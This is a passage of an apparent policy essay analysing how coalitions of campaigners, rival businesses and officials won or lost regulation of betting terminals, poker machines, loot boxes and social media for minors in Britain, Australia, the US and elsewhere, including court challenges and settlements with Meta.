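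Much of the money came from Derek Webb, a former professional poker player who had invented casino table games, including Three Card Poker. He and his partner, Hannah O'Donnell, founded and funded the Campaign for Fairer Gambling. Donoughue cites a newspaper estimate that Webb had spent £3 million on it by 2017 and given more than £500,000 to Labour and the Liberal Democrats. Philip Davies, a Conservative MP, called the campaign "a rich man's grudge match", and other opponents said that Webb's former casino business would benefit from limits on the terminals. In *Written evidence (GAM0027)*, Webb says he retired after selling his last business assets in 2011. If so, he knew the industry from the inside but no longer owned a business that could benefit. He also solved Olson's collective action problem by paying for a campaign that gamblers would never have organised themselves.

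The campaign's figures could be misleading. In 2013 it gave the *Guardian* an estimate that people had gambled £163 million on terminals in one poor Birmingham constituency. This was the total of all bets, which counts the same money again each time a player wins it and bets it again. Donoughue estimates that players lost about £7.3 million, less than a twentieth as much. The £163 million figure was accurate as a measure of betting, but most readers would have taken it as the amount lost, and several MPs repeated it or similar figures.

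Carolyn Harris, a Labour MP first elected in 2015, supported the campaign in Parliament and chaired an all-party group on the terminals. Such groups are informal and have no powers, but MPs can use them to hold hearings and publish reports that resemble those of official committees. According to the complaint published in the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Rectification* (2017), the group's funders included Webb's campaign, the pub chain JD Wetherspoon, the Hippodrome Casino, the machine maker Novomatic and Bacta, the trade association for arcade and pub machines.

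These businesses were the bootleggers, because their own machines mostly had a maximum stake of £2, so a £2 limit on the terminals would remove the bookmakers' advantage and cost the rivals nothing. The bookmakers refused to give evidence to the group, then condemned it as a "front" in the Association of British Bookmakers' *Bookies demand inquiry into 'deeply flawed' MPs’ FOBT report*. The association's chief executive complained to the Commissioner, who found several fairly minor breaches of the disclosure rules and no attempt to mislead. Moore (2017), in *The murky battleground over Fixed Odds Betting Terminals is of MPs’ making*, thought the MPs were right about the machines but had weakened their case by taking money from competitors. He also predicted that the tax revenue would keep the terminals running, but 15 months later ministers announced the £2 limit.

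The rivals' money does not explain why the limit was as low as £2. Bacta paid for research by Peter Collins, a specialist in gambling policy, who supported a large cut but preferred £10. He compared going too low to a universal speed limit of 4 miles an hour, which would prevent nearly all road deaths but make driving pointless. The pressure for £2 came from Webb, the councils, the churches and a petition with about 137,000 signatures. According to CMS, Crouch justified her decision partly by the number of such groups that had asked for it and the "strong public approval" this implied.

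### The bookmakers' defence

The bookmakers had argued for years that nobody had shown the terminals caused problem gambling. As the decision approached, they relied more on forecasts of economic damage. According to Zarb-Cousin's *Bookies warnings to government exposed as false*, they commissioned a report from the accountants KPMG and warned that a £2 limit would put 4,500 shops and 20,000 jobs at risk. Zarb-Cousin had worked for Webb's campaign and was not neutral, but the KPMG report did use "at risk" loosely. An MP told the House of Commons that just under half of the shops classed as at risk would still make a profit, of £20,000 a year or less. Shops did close after 2019, but people still disagree about how many closed because of the limit.

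Bacta commissioned its own forecast from the consultants NERA, who estimated that a £10 limit would close at most 11% of betting shops and a £20 limit none. Each side had paid for a forecast that supported its case, although the two forecasts assumed different limits and did not directly contradict each other. The bookmakers were not united. The Campaign for Fairer Gambling's *More evidence why the government should stop relying on reports* notes that Paddy Power Betfair, a member of the bookmakers' association, had criticised the KPMG report.

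Horse racing was a more sympathetic ally because it receives a levy on betting and sells race footage to betting shops. In the debate on the new limit (House of Commons, *Draft Gaming Machine (Miscellaneous Amendments and Revocation) Regulations 2018*, 2018), the Labour MP Conor McGinn cited racing's estimate that it might lose £50 million a year. He also pointed out that many betting shop workers were poor themselves. Ministers offered to review the racing levy but kept the limit.

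Donoughue, who ran a parliamentary group friendly to gambling and met the bookmakers often, calls their lobbying "atrociously poor". Members of the group urged them to lower the stake voluntarily, and they always refused. According to an industry rumour he repeats, the bookmakers knew by about 2016 that the terminals were finished and were holding out because managers' pay depended on current profits. Whether or not this is true, holding out would have made financial sense. With about 33,000 terminals each taking some £50,000 a year, every year of delay was worth around £1.7 billion before tax and costs. Olson's theory seems wrong about the final outcome, but it fits the first 15 years much better, because the bookmakers kept the money during that time.

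### The Treasury's interest

The government also earned money from the terminals by taxing machine profits. *Machine games duty and fixed-odds betting terminals* (2018), by the OBR, the official forecaster, shows that revenue from the tax on all gaming machines rose from £502 million in 2013–14 to £707 million in 2016–17. Most of the increase came from higher profits per terminal and a higher tax rate, so the longer ministers waited, the more revenue they stood to lose by restricting the terminals.

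In August 2017, Reuters' *UK finance minister blocks gambling curbs* (2017) repeated a newspaper report that the chancellor, Philip Hammond, had blocked a lower stake on fixed-odds betting terminals to protect the revenue from them. Crouch, who was running the review, called the report "Fake news", according to *UK chancellor blocks gambling curbs*. By the following spring the Treasury had reportedly dropped its opposition. The Christian Institute's *Final push for £2 FOBT stake as Treasury ‘drops opposition’* put the revenue at more than £450 million a year.

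That was less than a tenth of 1% of the government's income. A finance ministry may still fight for it, because ministers who want to restrict a product rarely have to find the replacement money. Here the Treasury raised the tax on online gambling to cover the loss. PoliticsHome's *Blow for Theresa May as Tracey Crouch resigns as minister* quotes the culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, saying that public services would otherwise have less funding and that the tax rise and the new rule should happen together. The need for revenue therefore delayed the rule but did not prevent it once the government had another source.

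The other source was also gambling. After 2019 the Treasury earned less from people's losses in betting shops and more from their losses on phones. A later chancellor, Rachel Reeves, raised online gambling tax even though the culture department had warned of job losses and a larger black market (City AM's *Treasury ignored DCMS gambling tax hike concerns before Budget raid*). When higher machine taxes were under discussion, the industry again forecast disaster, saying over 3,400 shops would close (Racing Post's *Tax proposals 'would close 3,400 betting shops'*). This time the threat to the industry's profits came from the Treasury. A high tax may discourage gambling, but it also gives the government a larger share of whatever people continue to lose.

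Timms writes in *A new era beckons for betting shops* that ministers would have cut the maximum stake five years earlier if the Treasury had not benefited from the revenue. He was the Treasury minister responsible for betting duty from 1999 to 2001, when the government planned the tax reform that made virtual roulette profitable. He says he had not heard of the terminals at the time. He asked the bookmakers to use the reform responsibly, and a man from Ladbrokes promised that they would. Timms later told the committee that approved the £2 limit, "Rarely have I been so badly misled." But in 2013 ministers also had no good evidence that a lower stake would reduce harm, so the revenue was probably not their only reason for the delay.

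### Tracey Crouch's resignation

The 2018 dispute over when the £2 limit should start shows that even a few months could matter. Crouch wanted April 2019, but the Budget that autumn set the date as October 2019. Wright denied that this was a delay, saying an earlier plan had been for April 2020. Hammond defended the extra time by citing figures of 15,000 to 21,000 job losses, which the Campaign for Fairer Gambling traced to the KPMG report.

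Crouch resigned on 1 November. In her letter, quoted in *Tracey Crouch resigns* (Kentish, 2018), she blamed "commitments made by others to those with registered interests". She added that two people a day took their own lives because of gambling problems, an estimate that covered every kind of gambling. Bush (2018) reported in *Conservative minister Tracey Crouch quits government over betting U-Turn* that the extra six months would bring the Treasury £1.15 billion. That figure can't be right, because the tax on all gaming machines in the country raised only about £700 million a year. If players were losing £1.7 billion a year on the terminals and the tax took a quarter, six months would have raised about £210 million.

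By then the campaign had allies across Parliament. The former Conservative leader Iain Duncan Smith had joined Harris in demanding an April date, and The Christian Institute collected protests from Boris Johnson and the Bishop of St Albans, among others. Theresa May had lost her majority in the 2017 election, so a fairly small number of Conservative rebels could defeat her. She gave way within two weeks. With a majority of 80, she might well have accepted the resignation and kept the October date.

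### The defeat of poker-machine reform in Australia

Australia's 2010 election also produced a government without a majority. Julia Gillard, the Labor leader, needed the support of several independent MPs to remain prime minister. One of them was Andrew Wilkie, a former intelligence analyst from Tasmania who wanted to reduce losses on poker machines. In a written agreement that September, she promised him mandatory pre-commitment by 2014. Players would have to set a limit on their losses before playing, and a card or similar device would lock them out of every machine once they reached it. If the law had not passed by May 2012, Wilkie would withdraw his support.

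The Productivity Commission had recommended a version of this system, and opinion polls generally found majorities in favour. The churches campaigned for it under Tim Costello, a Baptist minister, but the campaign had no ally in business that stood to profit from the restrictions. In Britain the terminals belonged to one part of the gambling industry, and the other parts wanted them restricted. In Australia clubs, pubs and casinos all had poker machines, and the supermarket company Woolworths had thousands through its pubs, so none of them would gain if the others lost.

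The clubs led the resistance. Many are non-profit associations that run restaurants, support local sports teams and have large memberships, so they could present themselves as neighbours, which a betting-shop chain could not. In 2011 they launched a campaign with a reported budget of A$20 million, calling the plan "un-Australian" and a "licence to punt". They concentrated on Labor MPs with small majorities in New South Wales and Queensland, and put some of those MPs' faces on posters. They argued that ordinary members would have to register to play for a few dollars, while addicts would set themselves high limits. The objection about addicts was reasonable, since the plan let players choose their own limits.

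Nervous Labor MPs began to press Gillard to back down. In November 2011 an opposition MP, Peter Slipper, became Speaker, which took a vote from the opposition and returned one to the government, so Gillard could survive without Wilkie. In January 2012 she replaced the promise with a trial in Canberra and a slower, voluntary system, and Wilkie withdrew his support the same day. Parliament passed the weaker law in November 2012. The trial never took place, and the next government repealed most of the law in 2014.

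Both minority governments changed course when the balance of votes in parliament changed. But Wilkie's influence depended on his own single vote, while the British campaigners had sympathisers in every party, enough to defeat the government in a vote. The Australian opposition had also promised to reverse the reform, so Gillard would have taken all the blame for it in marginal seats.

Tax revenue was a smaller obstacle for Gillard than for the states, because the states taxed poker machines and the federal government did not. According to the Productivity Commission's 2010 inquiry, gambling provided about a tenth of the taxes the states raised themselves, a far larger share than the terminals ever provided in Britain. Even so, only the states have attempted serious reform since, with mixed results.

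- **Tasmania** announced a mandatory card in 2022 with a default loss limit of A$100 a day, then postponed it and in 2025 shelved it.
- **Victoria** announced mandatory cards in 2023 and began a trial in some 40 venues in late 2025.
- **New South Wales**, which has about half the country's machines, nearly got a mandatory system from Dominic Perrottet, a premier from the centre-right Liberal Party, who lost the 2023 election. A panel appointed by his Labor successor recommended one by 2028.

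At the start of 2026, no state required a card with binding loss limits in ordinary pubs and clubs, and none had adopted the A$1 maximum bet. Casinos in Melbourne and Sydney had mandatory cards, but those followed inquiries that exposed money laundering, which gave governments a reason to act other than sympathy for gamblers.

### The alliance against social media for the young

In the early 2020s a much broader alliance formed to protect children on social media. Bereaved parents won it public sympathy and kept returning to legislatures after news coverage had declined. Doctors' organisations gave it authority, as did the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, when he called for warning labels on social media in 2024. Schools had a direct interest because they were paying for counsellors and dealing with phones in class. Seattle's public schools sued the large platforms in January 2023, and more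 than a thousand other school districts followed.

American state attorneys general were the most powerful campaigners for regulation. Most are elected, many hope to be governor, and a settlement with a technology company brings a state money and publicity. In October 2023 more than 40 of them, from both parties, sued Meta. They and the private lawyers who take such cases for a share of the winnings had the kind of concentrated interest that Olson thought the public never has. An attorney general can sue on behalf of all the teenagers whose depression is slightly worse because of Instagram and who can't organise a campaign themselves.

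Companies that stood to gain from regulation, which Yandle called bootleggers, also supported it, though they mattered less than in the betting-shop campaign. Microsoft, Snap and X endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act in the United States. Meta promoted laws that would make Apple and Google check users' ages in their app stores. In Australia, News Corp was in a dispute with Meta over payments for news. The Australian government first planned to exempt YouTube from its social media age limit, but Meta, Snap and TikTok objected, and the government withdrew the exemption in July 2025. The regulator had also advised against it, so the rivals' objections may have made little difference.

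The companies that opposed regulation had plenty of money. Meta alone spent about $24 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, and its trade group NetChoice fought the states in court. Money helped most where a single group of politicians could stop a bill. Nearly every US senator had backed the Kids Online Safety Act, but House leaders could stop it by not holding a vote. In Australia, the government and the main opposition party agreed on the age limit, which left the companies no major party to win over.

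The opponents included civil liberties groups as well as lobbyists. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the duty of care in the Kids Online Safety Act would lead platforms to remove lawful material about subjects such as sexuality as a precaution. Several gay and transgender organisations shared this fear until the bill's sponsors narrowed it in 2024. Age limits raise another objection, because a site would have to check every user's age to identify those under 16, and adults may have good reasons to stay anonymous. These objections would apply even if social media were as harmful as its harshest critics believe.

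Many children's organisations opposed bans as well. UNICEF Australia argued that an age limit would not fix what was wrong with the platforms. In Britain, the children's charity NSPCC and the Molly Rose Foundation said in January 2026 that a blanket ban was the wrong solution. They feared that children would move to less supervised sites and that companies would have less reason to make their products safe for teenagers. Bereaved parents were divided. Molly Russell's father, Ian, opposed a ban, while Esther Ghey, whose daughter Brianna was murdered by two teenagers in 2023, campaigned for one.

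The government listened more to parents in general than to the charities. *UK under-16 social media ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a public consultation drew more than 116,000 submissions and that 89% of the parents who replied wanted a legal minimum age. People who answer consultations tend to feel strongly, so support among all parents was probably lower. The paper also notes that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, was in political trouble and needed a clear success before a by-election. The charities had spent years building public concern about social media, but they could not control which remedy politicians chose.

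### Loot boxes and the missing alliance

Loot boxes had similar critics. England's Children's Commissioner called for restrictions in 2019, as did the head of mental health at NHS England in January 2020 and a House of Lords committee that July. In 2022 the Norwegian Consumer Council published a critical report that consumer groups in 18 countries supported. But these critics never formed a lasting campaign with its own money, staff and bloc of legislators.

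One reason is that no business wanted a ban on selling loot boxes to children. Publishers earned money from loot boxes, and Apple, Google and the console makers took a commission on each sale. Bookmakers and casinos had nothing to gain from a ban, since they were not allowed to sell to children anyway. A game company that disliked loot boxes could leave them out and advertise the fact, which is much cheaper than lobbying for a law. There was also no wealthy campaigner like Derek Webb, who funded the campaign against fixed-odds betting terminals in Britain.

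The people harmed were also hard to bring together. When a child spends £200 on player packs, the family argues about it, and the parent can often get a refund and change the password. The heaviest losses fall on a small number of buyers, many of them adults, who may be as embarrassed as other gamblers. Loot boxes cost schools nothing and had no shopfronts for councils to complain about. Players were the best organised group, as the *Battlefront II* revolt had shown, but they wanted fairer games, and many distrusted politicians who had spent years blaming video games for violence.

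British ministers could therefore treat betting terminals and video games differently. At the committee meeting that approved the £2 limit for the terminals, a Labour MP raised gambling in video games. The minister, Mims Davies, said the government was "aware of concerns" and would look closely at any evidence. The terminals had also raised concerns backed by incomplete evidence, but an organised campaign had opposed them, and several MPs at the meeting thanked its leaders by name.

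Brazil banned the sale of loot boxes to minors in one of the many provisions of a child-protection law. In August 2025 a Brazilian influencer known as Felca published a video about adults exploiting children online. Tens of millions of people watched it, and Congress then quickly passed the bill, which had been waiting since 2022. The ban did not need its own alliance of supporters because the one that had formed around child safety was enough to pass the bill.

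### Allies, opponents and the size of the demand

In the successful campaigns, someone with a concentrated interest acted on behalf of people whose losses were dispersed. Some of these allies were rival businesses, others were public officials, and one rich man made a large difference. This supports Olson and Wilson on how hard it is for the public to organise. It also suggests that Yandle's category of bootleggers is too narrow, because Newham's councillors and the American attorneys general had as much reason to persist as any arcade owner, though they were not selling anything. There are too few cases to tell whether such an ally is necessary or just very useful.

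An ally's interest can also affect what the rule covers. The £2 limit brought the terminals into line with the rivals' machines and left those machines unchanged, although some allowed a spin every few seconds. The campaigners' funders had no reason to ask whether £2 slot machines were safe, though that doesn't make the limit a bad rule.

The demands that succeeded were easy to repeat, such as a maximum stake of £2 or a minimum age of 16. Mandatory pre-commitment, which failed, took a paragraph to explain, while the clubs that opposed it could describe it in three words. The industries that lost were also usually divided. Paddy Power criticised the bookmakers' forecasts, and Snap supported a bill that Meta opposed, whereas Australia's clubs and pubs stayed united.

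### Protecting children and protecting adults

Parties that agree on little else often agree about protecting children. The main argument against paternalism is that adults should decide for themselves how to live, and even John Stuart Mill, its most famous proponent, did not apply it to children. Conservatives can support an age limit as a way to restore parents' authority, and socialists can support it as a way to restrain large companies, so neither has to give up a principle. An age limit is also only a minor inconvenience to most voters, who have to pass an age check, and the teenagers who lose their accounts are too young to vote.

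Restrictions on adults divide parties internally. Timms and McGinn, both Labour MPs, spoke as Christians in the debate on the £2 limit for gambling terminals. Timms called the terminals a "shameful racket". McGinn accepted that some cut in the maximum stake was inevitable, but he warned both conservatives and socialists against telling working-class people how to spend their wages, and suspected that some campaigners wanted to get rid of gambling altogether. Both men described real concerns, and no survey of harm could settle how much freedom some constituents should give up to protect others.

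Adults nonetheless got protection from the terminals, with support from every party. Timms even praised Duncan Smith, with whom he said he disagreed about "virtually everything". This was probably partly because only a few per cent of British adults played the terminals, and those who did could still bet on almost anything else. The Australian plan, by contrast, would have affected everyone who put money in a poker machine. Politicians seem willing to restrict adults' use of a product when most voters don't use it and wouldn't miss it.

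Loot boxes, social media and chatbots all have too many adult users to pass that test easily, so campaigners have good reason to ask for rules about minors. But such rules may miss many of the people with the most serious problems. Brazil's law, for example, protects a child who buys one loot box but not a 30-year-old problem gambler who spends half his wages on them.

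## The legal routes to regulation and how fast each one is

A government that wants to restrict a product can reinterpret an old law, ask the industry to regulate itself, pass a new law or sue. Japan applied a 35-year-old rule about prize cards to complete gacha and ended the practice within about eight weeks of the first press report. The US Kids Online Safety Act has not become law after almost five years, even though it has had the support of nearly every senator.

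### Reinterpreting an old law

In complete gacha, players paid for random draws and won a rare item if they collected a full set of other items. Most players would have found the cost of a set hard to guess. If a set has ten items and each is equally likely, the average number of draws needed is

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29

The first draw always produces a new item, but a player who has nine of the ten has a one in ten chance of drawing the last, so getting it takes ten draws on average. At ¥300 a draw, a common price, the whole set would cost about ¥8,800. Companies could also make one item much rarer than the others. An item with odds of 1% takes 100 draws on average, or ¥30,000.

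Japanese officials had already seen the design behind complete gacha in packets of sweets. A 1977 rule forbids "card matching", in which a business gives a prize to customers who collect a particular combination of cards or tokens. On 5 May 2012 the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported that the Consumer Affairs Agency was about to apply the rule to mobile games. On the next trading day, shares in the two leading platforms, GREE and DeNA, fell by about a fifth. Within days, the main platforms promised to drop complete gacha. The agency published its interpretation of the rule on 18 May, effective 1 July.

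The agency did not need a new law or evidence that players had been harmed. But the card-matching rule covers only prizes that a business adds to encourage another purchase. In ordinary gacha, the player buys the random item itself, so the rule doesn't apply, and companies kept selling it.

Belgium's reinterpretation of its gambling law in April 2018 reached much further, because the law covers games in which chance is only a secondary element. It was also less secure, because it was the regulator's opinion and no court had yet confirmed it. Electronic Arts at first kept selling its *FIFA* packs for money. It stopped in January 2019, after reports of a criminal investigation, but said it still disagreed with the regulator. The threat of prosecution was enough to stop a large company with a reputation to protect, though loot boxes remained on sale to Belgians in many mobile games.

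The Dutch regulator tried the same approach and lost. Dutch law requires a licence for any game with prizes in which chance picks the winners and players generally can't decisively influence the result. In April 2018 the regulator announced that four of the ten games it had studied broke this law. In October 2019 it ordered Electronic Arts to take paid packs out of *FIFA* in the Netherlands or pay €250,000 a week, up to a total of €10 million. A court later annulled this "fine".

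Chance decides which footballers are in a pack, but the two sides disagreed about what counted as the game. The regulator argued that opening a pack was a game in itself, while Electronic Arts said packs were part of a football game, which players win mostly by skill. A court in The Hague agreed with the regulator in October 2020, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, sided with the company in March 2022. It reasoned that players get most packs by playing and use the contents in matches, so the packs were not a separate game and needed no licence.

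Nearly four years had passed since the regulator's announcement, and some publishers, including Valve, had withdrawn features from Dutch players because of a legal interpretation that turned out to be wrong. The regulator can't easily try again under the same law, so a Dutch ban now depends on new legislation, probably the EU's Digital Fairness Act.

### Asking the industry to regulate itself

A voluntary code should be faster than a law, because nobody has to draft a bill or win a majority for it. The code that British bookmakers accepted for betting terminals in 2003 took about ten months, but the British code for loot boxes took nearly four years.

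The UK government asked the public for evidence on loot boxes in September 2020 and announced its decision in July 2022. It wanted companies to stop children from buying loot boxes without a parent's permission, and to give all players spending controls and clear information. Ministers said they would consider legislation if companies did too little. Officials then set up a working group with the industry. In July 2023 the trade body Ukie published 11 principles, which include telling customers before purchase that a game contains loot boxes, publishing the odds, and refunding parents whose children spend money without permission. Companies had a year to comply.

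Few mobile games followed Ukie's loot box rules. In a study published in 2025, Leon Xiao and Mie Lund checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain. Only about a quarter of the games with loot boxes disclosed them as promised, about a tenth gave the odds in the agreed way, and hardly any asked for a parent's consent. Ukie can't fine anyone, and some of the companies behind popular mobile games don't belong to it. Console games would probably have done better, because console makers have long offered parents a way to block spending, but many children play on phones.

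The code may have done more to delay legislation than to change the games. Ministers had a reason to wait for the principles in 2022, the deadline in 2023 and evidence of compliance in 2024. More than two years after the deadline, they still had not legislated, as they had threatened to. In their defence, the evidence that loot boxes cause harm was as incomplete as it had been in 2022, and a code is easy to abandon if the problem turns out to be small. But a government can learn from a voluntary code only if it decides in advance how much compliance is enough, and ministers set no figure.

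### Passing a new law

The Australian Parliament passed the government's social media bill eight days after its introduction on 21 November 2024. A Senate committee received about 15,000 submissions and held a single hearing of about three hours. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 102 votes to 13, the Senate passed it with amendments by 34 to 19 on 28 November, and the House accepted the amendments the next day.

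Parliament could work this fast partly because it left the hardest questions to the minister and the online safety regulator. The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts and sets a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million, but it doesn't list the platforms or explain which steps are reasonable. The minister settled the exemptions and the regulator wrote the guidance in the year after the vote. Parliament settled few details itself, but a late amendment protects privacy by stopping platforms from accepting only government identity documents as proof of age.

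Australia's age limit started 15 months after the prime minister promised it. That is still quick, but it is misleading to say that Australia made the rule in eight days. Both main parties support the law, so repeal is unlikely, but the courts could still overturn it. Reddit challenged it in the High Court in December 2025, arguing that it infringes the freedom of political communication that judges have found in Australia's constitution.

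Britain decided to copy the Australian model on 15 June 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) promised rules in Parliament before Christmas and an age limit in spring 2027. It also promised a minimum age of 18 for romantic companion chatbots. The government met the Christmas deadline for the social media rules, even though Andy Burnham had since replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), ministers laid regulations before Parliament on 8 December that will apply from 26 May 2027, just over 11 months after the decision.

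Using regulations saves time because Parliament can normally only accept or reject them as a whole. These ones define a platform partly by the features that hold people's attention. They cover services on which users see each other's content and which have either

- an infinite feed, or
- persuasive features such as visible likes, posts that expire or a recommendation algorithm, together with prominent ways to interact with other users.

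Ministers expect the rules to cover 11 services, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Discord and Pinterest. Messaging and music apps are not covered. A definition based on features can apply to platforms that don't exist yet. A company might avoid the rules by removing the features, which would be a good result if those features cause the harm.

Ofcom, the British regulator, will publish the official list of services only in May, when the rules begin. The government has put off the limits on livestreaming and on strangers contacting children, which it announced in June, to a second set of regulations due by May. Those regulations will also cover overnight curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds and stop platforms from offering infinite feeds to people without an account. That last rule closes a gap in the first set, because a 15-year-old who loses an account might otherwise be able to scroll without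 one.

The US Congress has taken much longer over the Kids Online Safety Act. Most legislators in both chambers have voted for some kind of law, but they disagree about the duty of care, as Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) explains. A week before the House passed its package without a duty of care, Senator Richard Blumenthal called the text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

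The dispute is partly about how to write rules for a product that keeps changing. A duty of care tells companies to prevent certain harms and leaves regulators and courts to judge whether a design complies. It can cover features that don't exist yet, but companies can't be sure what it requires, which worries civil liberties groups. A list of required settings is easier to follow but also easier to design around. Australia avoided this argument by choosing an age limit, but left its regulator to settle a similar question about what counts as reasonable.

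### Free-speech challenges to American state laws

American states have passed laws much faster than Congress, but federal judges have often decided when companies must obey them. The trade group NetChoice, whose members include Meta, Snap, X and Reddit, has sued many states, arguing that these laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The outcome often depends on which test the judges apply. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass *strict scrutiny*, and few do. The state has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts as little speech as possible. If a law is neutral about content, the state only has to show that the law serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. For several years NetChoice usually won in the lower courts, but in 2026 appeals courts began to side with the states.

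| State | What the law requires | Passed | Blocked | Appeals court ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Parental consent under 16 | July 2023 | January 2024 | June 2026, for the state |
| Florida | No accounts under 14, consent at 14 and 15 | March 2024 | June 2025 | October 2026, for the state |
| Georgia | Age checks, parental consent under 16 | April 2024 | June 2025 | October 2026, for the state |
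| Tennessee | Parental consent under 18 | May 2024 | Not by August 2026 | August 2026, for NetChoice |

Ohio's law is the clearest example of the delay. A judge blocked it days before it was due to start, and it stayed blocked for almost two and a half years. The appeals court then upheld it under strict scrutiny, which surprised many free-speech lawyers. In 2011 the Supreme Court had struck down a California law on selling violent video games to children because the state's studies showed at best a slight correlation with aggression. The appeals judges thought Ohio had better evidence, including the Surgeon General's findings on social media. Reason's *6th Circuit backs ban on Ohio minors using social media* (2026) reported that they called the law only a "marginal burden" on speech.

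Mike Masnick's *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment* (2026) is a scathing reply to the ruling, pointing out that the Surgeon General had also found no proof of cause and had described social media as a lifeline for some gay and transgender teenagers. Masnick is right about the evidence, because the average associations for social media are small. A court that applied the 2011 decision as written might well have struck the law down, as one of the judges wanted to do. NetChoice said in October that it would ask the Supreme Court to hear the case (MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026)).

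Florida had an easier legal test to pass. Its law covers platforms that many children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one "addictive" feature, so the judges thought it was probably neutral about content. They wrote that it would likely survive because of the state's interest in "protecting minors from social media addiction" (Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* (2026)). If other courts agree, a law written around design features will be easier to defend than one written around harmful material.

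The same appeals court ruled for Georgia a day later, on narrower grounds. NetChoice had asked it to strike down the whole law, which required showing that the law's unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. According to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026), the judges complained that NetChoice had not provided a full list of the members affected. They did not decide that the law was constitutional, so a company could return with a better-prepared case.

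Recent court rulings on state laws have been mixed. In late August, an appeals court revived NetChoice's attempt to block Tennessee's social media law (MediaPost, *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says*, 2026). In July, the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law requiring parents' permission for most app downloads, but only while the lawsuits against it continue (Totenberg and Martin, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). Until the Supreme Court fully decides one of these cases, teenagers' rights online will depend on the state they live in.

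### Suing over the design

For decades, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 kept most lawsuits against social media companies from reaching a jury. Under this law, a platform isn't responsible for what its users post. Parents whose daughter saw posts about self-harm on Instagram could not easily sue the company, because other people had written the posts.

Lawyers got around this by suing over features the companies had built themselves, arguing that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters were product defects, like faulty brakes in a car. The distinction between design and content isn't perfectly clean, since infinite scroll keeps people watching only if the videos interest them. But a judge can turn it into a workable instruction for jurors, who in the Los Angeles case had to ignore the content the plaintiff had watched.

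The Los Angeles case was a *bellwether*, one of a few representative lawsuits that courts often try first when thousands of people bring similar ones. The verdict binds only the parties, but it helps both sides estimate what the other cases are worth, and many of those cases then settle. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). If the plaintiffs won half of them and received $6 million each, the companies would owe $6 billion. This is only an illustration, because lawyers choose strong cases for early trials and some of the other plaintiffs are school districts.

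The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or KGM. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine or eleven (reports differ), and blamed them for worsening her depression and poor body image. Meta, which owns Instagram, pointed to abuse recorded in her medical files and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Google, which owns YouTube, said she had watched its short videos for about a minute a day on average. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial.

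On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, and put 70% of the blame on Meta. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) explains that the plaintiff's lawyers had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently disagreed.

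The verdict doesn't settle the scientific dispute about social media and mental health. The jurors considered the case of one heavy user and saw internal company documents, and a product can badly harm one person even if its average effect is small. Both companies said they would appeal. The damages were trivial for companies of their size, and the jury did not order them to change their feeds.

### The New Mexico award

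The $942 million award against Meta that press reports often mention comes from a separate lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, and combines two decisions. On 24 March 2026, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. In August a judge added $567 million after finding that the company had contributed to a mental health crisis among the state's young people (Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*).

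Of the $942 million that Meta was ordered to pay New Mexico, $567 million is for a fund to repair the damage, including $420 million for treatment, though *New Mexico Fines Meta $942 Million as "Public Nuisance"* (Terrell, 2026) calls the whole sum a fine. The $942 million is separate from the $25 billion judgment that New Mexico won in October 2026, which concerned privacy and content moderation on Facebook (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

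Torrez had also wanted the judge to change Meta's recommendation systems, which proved harder for the state to get than nearly a billion dollars. The judge required better detection of children under 13 but refused to order changes to the algorithms because of concerns about Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

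### Meta's settlement with the states

The other states got Meta to change its apps through a settlement. Dozens of attorneys general had sued Meta in October 2023, and the federal trial began in Oakland in August 2026. *Meta’s $18 Billion Settlement* (Cobb, 2026) reports an estimate that Meta could have owed up to $1.4 trillion. A court was unlikely to award anything close to that, but even a small fraction would have been enormous.

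On 26 August, the second week of the trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Only New Mexico and Florida stayed out, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years and did not admit wrongdoing. Some reports, such as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), give a lower figure, probably because they leave out a separate agreement with Texas. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) includes that agreement in its total of about $18 billion. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that a federal judge had approved a $17.1 billion deal with 29 of the states after pressing the lawyers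 on its details.

The main changes for users under 18 are:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a block on using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no visible counts of likes
- stronger age checks, with outside audits and targets for how often they mistake a minor for an adult.

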